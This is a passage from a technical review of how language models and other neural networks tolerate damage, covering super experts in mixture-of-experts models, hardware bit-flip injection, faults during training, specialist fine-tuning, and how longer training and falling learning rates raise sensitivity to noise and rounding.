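| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

The last two rows use harder tests, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Removing three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its score on GSM8K, without long reasoning, from 89.6 to 42.4. Removing the same three lowered its score on harder mathematics problems, with long reasoning, from 88 to 1.4, and nearly every answer repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

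Perplexity was a poor warning sign of this in DeepSeek-R1. It rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, while the model's score on the same mathematics problems fell from 97.6 to 4.

As with super weights, random removal rarely hits the parts the model depends on most. Removing three experts at random from Qwen3-30B-A3B has about a one in 680 chance of including a super expert. The researchers also removed random experts from the same layers as the super experts, again with almost no effect, so not every expert in these layers is critical.

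In their Shapley analysis, Dixit and colleagues found that one expert in Mixtral, number 3 in layer 1, mattered far more than the others across all their tasks. Removing it cut average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference. The search for super experts independently identified the same one using a different method.

### Why a few experts matter so much

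In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gives the first token of the text exceptionally high scores for the super experts, while it spreads its scores for other tokens more evenly. Unusually large weights in each super expert's down projection then make its output for the first token enormous.

The residual stream carries this output through almost all the later layers. Such values, called massive activations, can be up to 100,000 times larger than ordinary ones. They cause the attention heads in later layers to give the first token a large share of their attention, even though that token usually means little. Such a token is called an attention sink.

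Attention sinks probably exist because a head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) cites earlier research that traces sinks to this constraint.

Removing all three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated its massive activations, and the first token received roughly 90% less attention. Because every later token attends to the first one, removing them changed how the model processed the whole text.

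Dense models, which have no separate experts, depend on super weights in the same way. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer, whereas in Qwen3-30B-A3B three experts in successive layers build them up. Dividing a model into experts therefore determined which parts contain this weak point but did not create it.

Super experts respond strongly to the first token whatever the text is about, rather than specialising in a subject. The researchers found the same ones whether they used web pages, encyclopedia articles, Chinese exam questions, mathematics problems or computer code. The super experts also stayed the same after further training turned the base models into assistants. They are still highly specialised in the sense that matters for fault tolerance, because no other expert can replace them.

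This helps reconcile the findings on super experts with those of the audit by Engmann and colleagues. The audit removed experts at one position at a time, and a randomly chosen position is rarely the first token, so the attention sink usually survived. Both studies included DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the audit covered layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26, and the model's super experts are in layers 3 and 4. The audit's finding that an expert's output size doesn't predict its importance therefore doesn't extend to super experts, which researchers identify by their extreme outputs.

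Backing up super experts would take little memory. A spare copy of all three in Qwen3-30B-A3B would add about 0.05% to the memory its experts occupy.

Designers can also try to remove a model's dependence on super experts. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a trainable bias that absorbs surplus attention, and LongCat-Flash's training penalises sinks and massive activations directly. These models should depend less on super experts, but confirming that would require a knockout test.

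### Repeated data and dropout

How hard an expert is to replace depends partly on the training data. Jha and colleagues trained MoE and dense models on a fixed amount of text, but varied how much of it was unique. In the most extreme comparison of how much knockouts hurt performance, the models saw the same text 32 times.

MoE models did better than dense models when all the text was new, but their performance began to fall at four repetitions, compared with eight for the dense models. By 32 repetitions the dense models were ahead.

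Removing an individual expert also did more damage when the training text was repeated. Going from fresh text to 32 repetitions raised the typical damage by a factor of 1.1 in models with 16 experts per layer and 2.3 in models with 128. Jha and colleagues suggest that this happens because routing settles early. A tenth of the way through training, about 60% of tokens already kept the same top expert from one check to the next, and by the end over 95% did. Each expert therefore receives the same small share of the text repeatedly and can memorise it.

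Morcos and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Networks that had to memorise their training data depended more on individual neurons. In both cases, losing parts did more damage as the model got worse at handling new data, so this kind of specialisation makes a model more fragile with little benefit.

Dropout reduced how much removing experts hurt performance at every level of repetition. Jha and colleagues conclude that it worked by changing what the experts learned, since routing still settled early. Strong dropout made the models worse when most of the text was new, but much better when it was highly repetitive. With enough dropout, MoE models did better than dense ones even after 64 repetitions.

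Some methods of preventing overfitting do not spread work out in this way. Dixit and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, some with a penalty on large weights. Removing the 40 most useful neurons reduced accuracy to 50% in the unpenalised networks and to chance in the penalised ones, because the penalty had concentrated the work in a few neurons.

### Training a model to lose experts

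Dropout can also target whole experts. In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small model of how brain regions cooperate. The model had three layers, each with two small recurrent networks of different sizes and a connection that skipped the layer. They trained it on 82 simple cognitive tasks, such as responding to one signal and withholding a response to another.

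The model without expert dropout averaged 98.2% accuracy. Cook and colleagues then blocked each expert whenever it supplied less than 2.5% of its layer's mixture (a routing weight below 0.025), and accuracy fell to 15.1%. A low routing weight was therefore a very poor sign that the model could do without an expert.

They next trained models that randomly lost weakly used experts. An expert with routing weight w dropped out with probability

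p = 0.8 × (1 − w/0.1) if w is below 0.1, and p = 0 otherwise.

An expert with a weight of 0.05, for example, dropped out 40% of the time. After this training, blocking weakly used experts reduced accuracy only from 86.5% to 77.7%. (Those figures come from a figure caption. The main text gives 98.2% to 16.4% without expert dropout and 85.8% to 74.4% with it, which makes little difference to the conclusion.)

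Cook and colleagues describe the effect on normal performance as relatively minor, but the intact model's error rate rose from 1.8% to 13.5%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often damage occurs. If q is the share of the time that the weakly used experts are missing, the tolerant model has the higher average accuracy when

86.5 − 8.8q > 98.2 − 83.1q,

which requires q to be above about 0.16. The figures in the main text put the threshold at about 0.18. For a system that loses these experts less than 15% of the time, the fragile version does better on average, though an operator may still prefer the tolerant one if a near-total failure would be very costly.

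The training also never removed an expert with a weight of 0.1 or more, so it did not prepare the model to lose the experts it relied on most. A layer with only two networks and a skip connection has far fewer possible substitutes than a layer of a large language model, so the trade-off for tolerance could be quite different there.

### When specialisation helps with noisy inputs

Modular routing may make a model more robust to noise, which is a separate matter from losing experts. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) compare dense and MoE-like predictors with the same total number of parameters in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*. They assume that the input features fall into blocks, all of them noisy, and that only one block is relevant to any given example. A dense predictor takes in noise from every block, while a router that picks the right expert excludes the noise from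 irrelevant blocks.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are four equally common blocks with one feature each. The relevant feature has a variance of 1 and equals the number to predict, the irrelevant ones are zero, and noise with a variance of 0.25 affects all four. The best linear expert multiplies its noisy feature by 0.8 and has an average squared error of

(1 − 0.8)² + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.20.

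The best dense predictor has to use one set of weights for every example. It multiplies each of the four features by 0.5, for an error of

(1 − 0.5)² + 4 × 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.50.

The dense predictor does worse partly because it picks up noise from four features, and partly because it has to give the relevant feature less weight to limit that noise.

Real features don't separate into blocks so neatly. Sun and colleagues gradually mixed the blocks together in a simulation where the router made no mistakes. The routed predictor's advantage stayed at 9 to 10 percentage points throughout, so it does not depend on completely separate blocks, at least under perfect routing.

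Tests on real models gave mixed results. Sun and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a small language model, then added strong noise. Routed classifiers lost less accuracy than three types of dense classifier on three text datasets. But on AG News, which sorts news stories by topic, the routed classifiers lost more, at 7.8% compared with 3.9% to 6.0% for the dense classifiers.

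Two large image classifiers, one MoE and one dense, both scored over 84% on clean images, but under the heaviest noise the MoE model scored 59.7% and the dense one 46.6%. Routing may explain only part of this 13-point gap, because the MoE model also used larger images (384 pixels wide rather than 224) and a different training recipe.

Under the theory, the advantage can also reverse if a disturbance is large enough to send an input to the wrong expert, which has learned nothing about the relevant features. Sun and colleagues show that a dense predictor can do better in some such cases because it still uses the block containing those features.

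## Hardware bit errors injected into language models

The experiments so far removed or silenced parts of a network. Hardware faults often leave a part running with a wrong number in it, which can do more harm. One flipped bit can produce an enormous value. In El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's analysis, a single neuron producing such a value can ruin a network's output.

A soft error is a flipped bit that leaves the hardware undamaged. Cosmic radiation and fluctuations in voltage or temperature can cause soft errors. Natural soft errors are too rare to study one by one, so researchers inject artificial ones and compare the results with a fault-free run.

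### Why the position of the bit matters

Many language models compute in float16, a 16-bit number format. Bit 15 gives the sign, bits 14 to 10 form an exponent E, and bits 9 to 0 form a fraction M, called the mantissa. The value is

± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024).

For 0.75, E is 14 and M is 512. Flipping bit 0, the lowest mantissa bit, raises M to 513 and the value to about 0.7505. Flipping bit 14, the highest exponent bit, raises E to 30 and the value to 49,152. Bit 14 is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, a range that includes almost all of a typical model's weights, so flipping it usually makes a number far too large.

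The number format limits how large the error can get. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits instead of five, and flipping the highest one turns 0.75 into about 2.6 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer has no exponent. If each unit stands for 0.01, the computer stores 0.75 as 75, and flipping the top bit gives −53, or −0.53, which is still an ordinary size for a weight.

Chai and colleagues flipped bits in graphics processor (GPU) instructions, which use 32-bit registers. Flips in the lowest 13 bits silently corrupted the output less than 1% of the time. Flips in the highest exponent bit did so about 24% of the time in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. Many other flips crashed the program, and over 90% of the crashes came from accessing an invalid memory address.

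### When the fault strikes

Huang and colleagues built a tool called LLMFI that injects a fault at a chosen place and moment. They used it on three open models with about four to nine billion parameters (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B), running 13 tests of reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming. Computation faults flipped one bit in an intermediate result, while memory faults flipped one bit in a stored weight, which stayed wrong for the rest of the answer.

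The table gives average accuracy for the three models on two of the tests. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and HumanEval requires writing short programs.

| Test and fault | No fault | Fault while reading the prompt | Fault at the first token | Fault at a later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, computation | 83.71 | 82.81 | 79.47 | 83.71 |
| BoolQ, memory | 83.71 | 82.05 | 83.12 | 83.71 |
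| HumanEval, computation | 42.43 | 40.18 | 38.48 | 41.99 |
| HumanEval, memory | 42.43 | 38.23 | 37.43 | 41.85 |

On BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so a later fault cannot change it. When the model generated a program, memory faults did more damage than computation faults because the model kept using the corrupted weight, whereas a computation fault occurred only once.

The small losses at later tokens are partly an artefact, because Huang and colleagues chose the step for each fault at random from up to 512, and many programs end well before that. When they injected 100 faults at every fourth step of one mathematics problem, faults at most steps had almost no effect, but faults at two steps reduced accuracy by up to 10%. They suspect that these two steps produced tokens that the reasoning depends on, such as numbers used in the calculation.

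Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger campaign of over 13 million injections in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*. On average, the models lost 2.28% of their normal performance. The worst loss was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics. To simulate memory faults, the researchers flipped two bits in the same weight, because error-correcting memory repairs single flips. A wrong weight affects every token the model processes with it, while a wrong intermediate result at first affects only one token, and the next normalisation step often shrinks the error. Most of the wrong mathematics answers were fluent and only subtly wrong, except in Qwen2.5-7B after memory faults, where garbled text was more common.

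### Which layers are fragile

In Phi, computation faults in any of the first 29 layers left accuracy on a science test between 81.3% and 82.2%, while faults in the last three layers left it between 80.2% and 80.4%. This small difference may be because later layers can dilute an early error, whereas an error near the end passes through few layers before reaching the token scores.

The differences within the last layer were larger. An MLP expands each token's vector (from 3,072 numbers to 16,384 in Phi) and then contracts it. Errors in the contraction (the down projection) did the most harm, reducing Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.0% to 76.8%, and errors in the expansion did the least.

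Huang and colleagues attribute this to the change in dimension. Expansion spreads information over many numbers, so one wrong number is a small share of the result and later sums tend to average it out. Contraction packs the same information into fewer numbers, so each error counts for more. But the comparison doesn't isolate this effect. The down projection also writes directly to the residual stream, so its errors skip the steps inside the MLP that could dampen them.

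Huang and colleagues also corrupted the intermediate results that a model saves from the prompt. This lowered scores by less than one percentage point on average, but the effect differed greatly between neighbouring layers. Phi scored 82.5% on the science test with faults in layer 8's saved results and 73.3% with faults in layer 9's.

### Safer formats, with exceptions

In LLMFI's tests, float16 models recovered better from bit flips than bfloat16 models, and models that used integers recovered best. Sun and colleagues also found that 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all of their performance after faults that harmed the bfloat16 version. Compression usually removes spare capacity, but here the compressed models tolerated faults better.

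However, some compressed formats make many weights depend on the same stored bits, so one flipped bit can corrupt them all. In *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026), one flip changed a single weight in an uncompressed model but 70 weights under AWQ, a common compression method. In simulations of two schemes that chain blocks of weights together, one flip altered 7.3 million weights in a single matrix of Llama-3-8B under one scheme and 16.8 million under the other.

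Models with ordinary 8-bit integer weights can also fail badly on rare occasions. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three per 10,000, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity stayed near its normal value in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

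Liu and Chen then took some of the collapsed trials and replayed the flips separately. In these cases a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse. The responsible weights all multiplied the same input, channel 706, which reached a value of about 6 when its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The error in a layer's output is

error in the output = input × error in the weight,

so the same flip did about 30 times as much damage on that channel as on a neighbour at the top of its range. As with super weights, the danger came from a modest number multiplying an extreme one.

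Liu and Chen reduced the danger by mixing the channels so that no single channel carried such a large value. The mixing leaves the calculation unchanged apart from rounding. They saw no collapses in 1,000-trial tests with random bit flips, but the mixing added 5–14% to the time to read a prompt and up to 10% to the time for each later token.

Larger models were not consistently more resistant to bit flips. Chai and colleagues found that larger models in a family tolerated more single flips, but on several tests their accuracy fell faster as flips accumulated. Sun and colleagues found no clear trend with size across Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

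### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini, a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters, with Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 41.9 billion. The table shows how many percentage points each lost after one bit flip.

| Test and fault | Stage | Dense | MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science), computation | Prompt | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| ARC, computation | First token | 3.44 | 2.59 |
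| ARC, memory | Prompt | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| ARC, memory | First token | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| BoolQ, computation | Prompt | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| BoolQ, computation | First token | 4.65 | 3.87 |
| BoolQ, memory | Prompt | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| BoolQ, memory | First token | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The models were about equally resilient to computation faults, with each doing better at one stage. The MoE model was more resilient to memory faults in all four comparisons. Many bit flips landed in weights it never used, because only 20–30% of its experts were active during these tests.

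This advantage is per flip, and each run had exactly one flip regardless of model size. At the same error rate per bit of memory, the MoE model would have about 11 times as many flips as the smaller dense model. Since each flip did between 48% and 89% as much damage, the MoE model's expected accuracy loss over the same period would be roughly five to ten times as large. A dense model of equal size would have just as many flips and no idle experts to reduce their effect, but Huang and colleagues did not test one.

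The two models come from the same series, which removes some differences in design and training, but they differ in size as well as in their use of experts, so this one pair can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of size. Sun and colleagues got a different result when they compared a Llama 3.2 model that chooses two of eight experts with a dense 3-billion-parameter relative. After memory faults, the MoE model did slightly worse than the dense one on multiple-choice tests, but better on translation and answering questions in words.

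They attribute this to how often a model uses a faulty expert. While the model reads a prompt, about a quarter of the tokens go through that expert. Attention then spreads the error to other tokens, which may cause later routers to choose different experts. A multiple-choice test ends once the model has read the prompt, but in a longer answer most new tokens bypass the faulty expert, so its influence weakens. It remains unclear whether MoE models are more resilient on multiple-choice tests, because the two studies disagree and used different faults and models.

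Routers are sensitive to errors. When Sun and colleagues injected memory faults only into the routers, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs. Just under half of those runs produced at least one different token, and a standard score for translation quality fell by 2.1% overall. Huang and colleagues warn that a single router error can cause severe damage, but routers hold less than 0.1% of the parameters, so random bit flips rarely hit them.

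*HDA-MoE* (2026) suggests why choosing the wrong expert often does little harm. Replacing a chosen expert with one that had narrowly missed selection usually left the layer's output very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.949 across four models. Some of this similarity must come from the other chosen experts, which were not replaced. Replacing the top-ranked expert changed the output more.

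### Faults during training

After the forward pass, each training step has a backward pass that computes the gradient, which is how much the prediction error would change with each weight. An algorithm called the optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into matrix multiplications while training small Llama-style models. Only flips in exponent bits had measurable effects. Faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances, but faults in the backward pass could corrupt the weights.

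The damage depended heavily on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, a 60-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of about 74, both without faults and with faults in one step in a thousand. Perplexity rose to about 76 with faults in one step in a hundred, 118 with one in ten, and 1,600 with faults in every step. When faults were occasional, the optimiser had time to recover during the clean steps between them.

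Gradient clipping prevents much of the damage. If the gradient's overall size exceeds a limit τ, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by τ/size. Without clipping, one enormous gradient can stop training permanently, because AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each update by a running measure of past gradient sizes. Once that measure becomes infinite, the affected weights never change again.

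If the gradient's size is infinite, clipping loses all the information from that step, because τ/size is zero. In a job that averages gradients across thousands of machines, one faulty machine could waste the work of all the others on that step, although Altenbernd and colleagues tested only a single GPU.

The same averaging can also protect a training run. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated a lasting defect in one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs of two GPT-2 models, using error patterns from simulations of the GPU's circuits. Errors in the gradients for the weights did little harm, because averaging over 16 GPUs diluted them and the optimiser smoothed out the rest. Errors in a layer's output, or in the gradients passed back between layers, did more harm because they spread before any averaging. The harm from faulty layer outputs conflicts with Altenbernd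 and colleagues' finding that the forward pass is robust, possibly because the simulated defects corrupted whole patterns of numbers.

Defects active in up to 1% of steps had no clear effect on final perplexity. Damage appeared at 5% and above, though even a defect active in every step usually had little effect. In float16, the median run with such a defect finished at a perplexity of 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of runs finished above 192.

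The number format affected how runs failed. The table shows the outcomes for the smaller model. BF16 is bfloat16, and FP8 is an 8-bit format with an exponent.

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Finished, but changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because its surviving runs varied least, although FP8 runs also crashed most often. An operator who can replace the faulty GPU and restart may prefer an obvious crash to a model with undetected damage. Some of the larger models finished with near-normal perplexity but did worse on tests of reading and reasoning.

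An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with "keys" from earlier tokens to set how much attention each receives, then combines their "values" in those proportions. Xia and colleagues found that errors in queries and keys left the largest deviations at the end of training, because they redirected attention and so biased later updates, while errors in values and MLPs mostly faded.

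Real faults seem broadly similar to the milder injected ones. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. Most disturbances were small, but models still ended up with different weights, and prediction error sometimes spiked.

### Protecting only the fragile parts

Damage is concentrated in a few places, so engineers can protect those and leave the rest unprotected. One method uses checksums. Suppose a layer multiplies the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6), giving 17 and 39. Adding the rows first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the same column gives 56, which should equal 17 + 39. If the totals differ, there was an error in the calculation.

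Huang and colleagues used checksums only in layers that keep or reduce the dimension. This prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss while covering about 31% of the matrix arithmetic. They estimated the overhead from the number of operations rather than measuring it. This kind of checksum can't detect a weight that was already wrong in memory, because both sides of the comparison use that weight.

Another method computes the first token twice and starts again if the two results differ. It caught 82.2% of the harmful computation faults and made users wait 3.37% longer for the first token. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the saved results from the prompt, which both calculations use.

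Switching Phi's down projections to 8-bit integers is harder to justify. On the science test, the switch raised accuracy after a first-token fault from 81.76% to 83.01% but lowered fault-free accuracy from 85.20% to 84.39%. It improves average accuracy only if such faults affect more than 39% of answers, far more than they would on any usable machine.

To protect training, Altenbernd and colleagues watched for sudden jumps in the size of weight updates and repeated any suspicious step. In stress tests, each undetected fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. Detecting faults and repeating the affected steps restored the fault-free result, and detection slowed training by about 1%. However, they switched the faults off during the repeated steps, which a lasting defect might also corrupt.

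Xia and colleagues compute queries and keys twice and monitor the residual stream for unusual growth. They also scale up gradients to make bit flips in them less harmful. In bfloat16, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has a 0 in the exponent bit worth 16, so flipping that bit multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the software multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵, the bit becomes a 1, and the same flip divides by 65,536 instead. The software undoes the scaling before it updates the weights. The full method slowed training by 1.65% in one model and 6.76% in another. With 100,000 corrupted values in each injection, unprotected training broke down, while protected training finished with perplexity about 0.17 above normal.

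These tests used faults of the kind each method was designed to catch, and the methods may work less well on real hardware faults. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines and mostly failed to detect the errors, probably because the defects lay outside the units that multiply matrices.

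## Training experiments on narrow, long-trained and modular models

Damaging a trained model shows how fragile it is, but not why. Researchers can investigate the cause by training models in different ways and comparing how fragile they are.

### Specialists and the router that serves them

Companies often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) asked whether a customer-support service should fine-tune a separate model for each task or one model for all of them. They fine-tuned 13 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, training some versions on one task and others on four tasks together.

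The table shows three of the tasks for Qwen3-8B. In the response task, the model decides whether to call a software tool, ask a follow-up question or decline to answer. The scores measure how many words an output shares with a reference answer.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Answering questions | Summarising dialogue | Responding to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.0 | 38.2 | 29.4 |
| Specialist in the task | 39.6 | 53.0 | 42.3 |
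| Response specialist | 18.1 | 14.4 | 42.3 |
| Trained on all four tasks | 39.8 | 52.6 | 42.1 |

Narrow training improved the response specialist at its own task but made it lose much of its earlier ability. It also had almost no advantage over training on all tasks, since the all-task model scored within half a point of each specialist. The gap was similarly small for most of the other models. The main exception was Qwen3-1.7B, whose specialists scored an average of 6.5 points higher than its all-task model on the company's private data.

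Some of the loss probably occurs because specialists answer in the wrong form, though such answers still fail the user. A specialist that had learned to reply with only a category label scored below 5 on every writing task, so those scores are weak evidence of what it still knew. Specialists did better on tasks whose output resembled what they had trained to produce. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained only to list follow-up actions scored 57.1 on meeting summaries, compared with 52.4 before fine-tuning.

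A service made up of specialists needs a router to send each request to the right model. Suppose the router sends a share r of summary requests to the summary specialist and the rest to the response specialist. The service then does better than the all-task model only if

53.0r + 14.4(1 − r) > 52.6,

which requires the router to be right about 99% of the time. At 95%, the average score is 51.1. For answering questions, even a perfect router would not help, because the specialist is no better than the all-task model.

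Routing mistakes do much more harm here than inside a mixture-of-experts model, where sending a token to an expert that narrowly missed selection often does little harm, partly because other experts process the token too. Only one model handles a misrouted support request.

Specialists are also poor backups for one another. If the summary specialist crashes, the response specialist can take its requests but will answer most of them badly. Copies of the all-task model can handle any of each other's requests, like the pool of generalists in the earlier reliability example, but they all share any flaws from their training.

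Laskar and colleagues found a cheap way to recover some of a specialist's breadth, which is to average its weights with those of the original model:

merged weights = α × specialist + (1 − α) × original.

The label specialist scored 84.4 on its own task and 3.5 on meeting summaries. With α at 0.2, it scored 77.8 and 53.8. One set of weights could therefore hold most of the narrow skill and nearly all of the general skill, so the original training had discarded far more than necessary. For models with at least four billion parameters, an equal mix lowered scores on their own tasks by at most 2.6 points, averaged over each group of four. For the smallest model, the drop was 9.6 points on one group, which may mean that small models have less room for both skills.

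Training on one task after another did more harm. As a specialist, Qwen3-8B classified customers' intentions with 99.5% accuracy, but this fell to 25.9% after full fine-tuning on three more tasks. Accuracy was 78.6% with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices.

### Specialists on unfamiliar inputs

A fairer test gives specialists their own task with inputs unlike those they trained on. The question-answering data allowed such a test because the training examples were simulated and the test examples came from human experts. The two sets differed in document length, formatting and citation style.

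Specialists performed at least about as well as generalists. Laskar and colleagues give full results for seven models in their main comparison. The fully fine-tuned specialist beat the all-task version for five of them, by 0.5 to 5.7 points, and trailed by at most 0.3 points for the other two. Both versions did worse than the original model in all cases but one. Mixing in other support tasks evidently did not prepare a model for a different style of question. However, there were only 200 training examples, so the small amount of data may have done as much harm as the shift in style.

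Generalists have a clearer advantage in research on robots. *The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) reviews controllers made from identical copies of one small network, each of which must work in any position in the body. In work by Nadizar and colleagues, identical controllers adapted better to unfamiliar terrain than controllers that differed from one another. Mertan and Cheney found that repeated modules coped better with unfamiliar bodies than a single central network did. Christensen trained a swarm of up to about 3,500 modules solely to assemble into a given shape, but when he removed some, the rest rearranged themselves and restored the shape.

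The difference may come from the kind of variety in training. Training a copy to control a leg, a joint and a stump prepares it for changes in the body, but training a support model to summarise calls does not prepare it for a new style of question. The robot results call for some caution, because Kvalsund and Lepperød collected benefits that researchers had claimed for their own systems, and they note that theoretical results are still lacking.

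### Longer training and sensitivity to noise

Developers pre-train a language model on general text before fine-tuning it, and they have kept extending pre-training because it keeps improving the model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pre-training can also make the model harder to fine-tune.

Before fine-tuning, a saved version of OLMo-1B pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the longer-trained version was about 3% worse at following them and 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its overall performance had dropped to the level of a version with half as much pre-training.

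Springer and colleagues attribute this to progressive sensitivity, which means that a change of a given size to the weights does more harm the longer the model has trained. To test this without the complications of fine-tuning, they added random noise to every weight:

noisy weight = weight + γ × ε,

where ε comes from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread as the weights had before training, and γ sets the strength of the noise. They trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. At a fixed γ, the noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. Early in training, the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so the noisy model improved too. Later the balance reversed and the noisy model got worse, and this happened sooner when the noise was stronger.

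They also proved that the effect occurs in a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength s removes s² from the network's error. But noise in the weights now disturbs that feature as well, which adds 2dγ²s, where d is the width of the network and γ is the standard deviation of the noise. The net change in the noisy network's error is

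(2dγ² − s) × s.

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the error by 3, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The network in this proof is large enough to hold every feature. It becomes more sensitive because the weak features it learns late add more error through noise than learning them removes.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pre-training made small image models more stable when researchers disturbed their fine-tuning. It did not consistently stabilise language models, and sometimes made them less stable. One family of these language models was trained on the same text about 100 times, so repetition, which also made experts harder to remove, may have contributed to these results.

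Springer and colleagues did not see damage from overtraining in OLMo-7B after up to 3 trillion tokens, though it might appear with more. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that switching gradually from pre-training to fine-tuning, instead of all at once, reduced the damage.

The noise test also only loosely resembles hardware faults. It changes every weight slightly, while a bit flip may change one weight enormously. A long-trained model could be more sensitive to noise without being more sensitive to bit flips.

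### More text, or smaller steps?

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pre-training, so a later version of a model has trained both on more text and at a lower rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the lower rate is the main cause of the sensitivity.

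Their explanation depends on sharpness, which is how steeply the model's error rises as its weights move away from a low point. Picture the low point as the bottom of a valley with curvature λ. A step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by

1 − ηλ.

If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands further from the bottom than it started, so training cannot settle there. Lowering η from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the limit on λ from 2,000 to 20,000. The model can then settle in much narrower valleys, where a small change to the weights does more harm. Language models use more complicated optimisers, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that these follow the same rule.

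The measurements fit the explanation well. Rofin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of publicly available models and measured how much their predictions changed. The developers of Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B had kept the learning rate constant for most of training and then lowered it. In both models, sensitivity to the noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate fell. The amount SmolLM3 forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers do not claim that these correlations prove causation, and most of the fine-tuning experiments used models with one to three billion parameters.

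Evidence from compression supports the same conclusion. Rounding a model's weights to compress it changes all of them slightly at once. Earlier studies had concluded that rounding does more damage to models trained on more data. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute this in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. In SmolLM3, the damage rose at the very start of training, stayed roughly level for about ten trillion tokens, and then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. They also trained their own 160-million-parameter model, lowering the rate after different amounts of text, for totals of up to 100 billion tokens. The damage from rounding was about the same despite the different training lengths.

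The small models that Springer and colleagues trained all finished at a learning rate of zero, so a difference in the final rate can't explain their results. But the rate fell gradually over each run, so the longer runs also took more steps at low rates, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those steps from the effect of longer training. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated one of the earlier compression studies with a similar gradual schedule, damage from compression grew with the amount of training text. When they held the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and hardly at all in a 160-million-parameter one.

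Packing more into the same weights may use up their slack and make a model more sensitive to rounding. How much the model learned is a better test of this than the number of training tokens, since SmolLM3 was trained on trillions of tokens without becoming much more sensitive. Its prediction error levelled off while the learning rate was constant and dropped when the rate fell. Rounding damage followed roughly the opposite pattern, levelling off and then rising. The model therefore became more sensitive as it got better, which is what one would expect if new knowledge used up slack.

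However, a model can improve without becoming more vulnerable to rounding. In some of the small models, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that a different peak learning rate gave both lower prediction error and less damage from rounding. Averaging the weights of several versions of a model also helped, and for the larger OLMo 2 models, rounding did less damage to the average than to any of the individual versions. Slack therefore seems to depend on how training ends as well as on how much the model has learned.

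None of this shows that long-trained models are worse at losing whole parts. Springer and colleagues left pruning to future work.

### Modular and single networks of equal size

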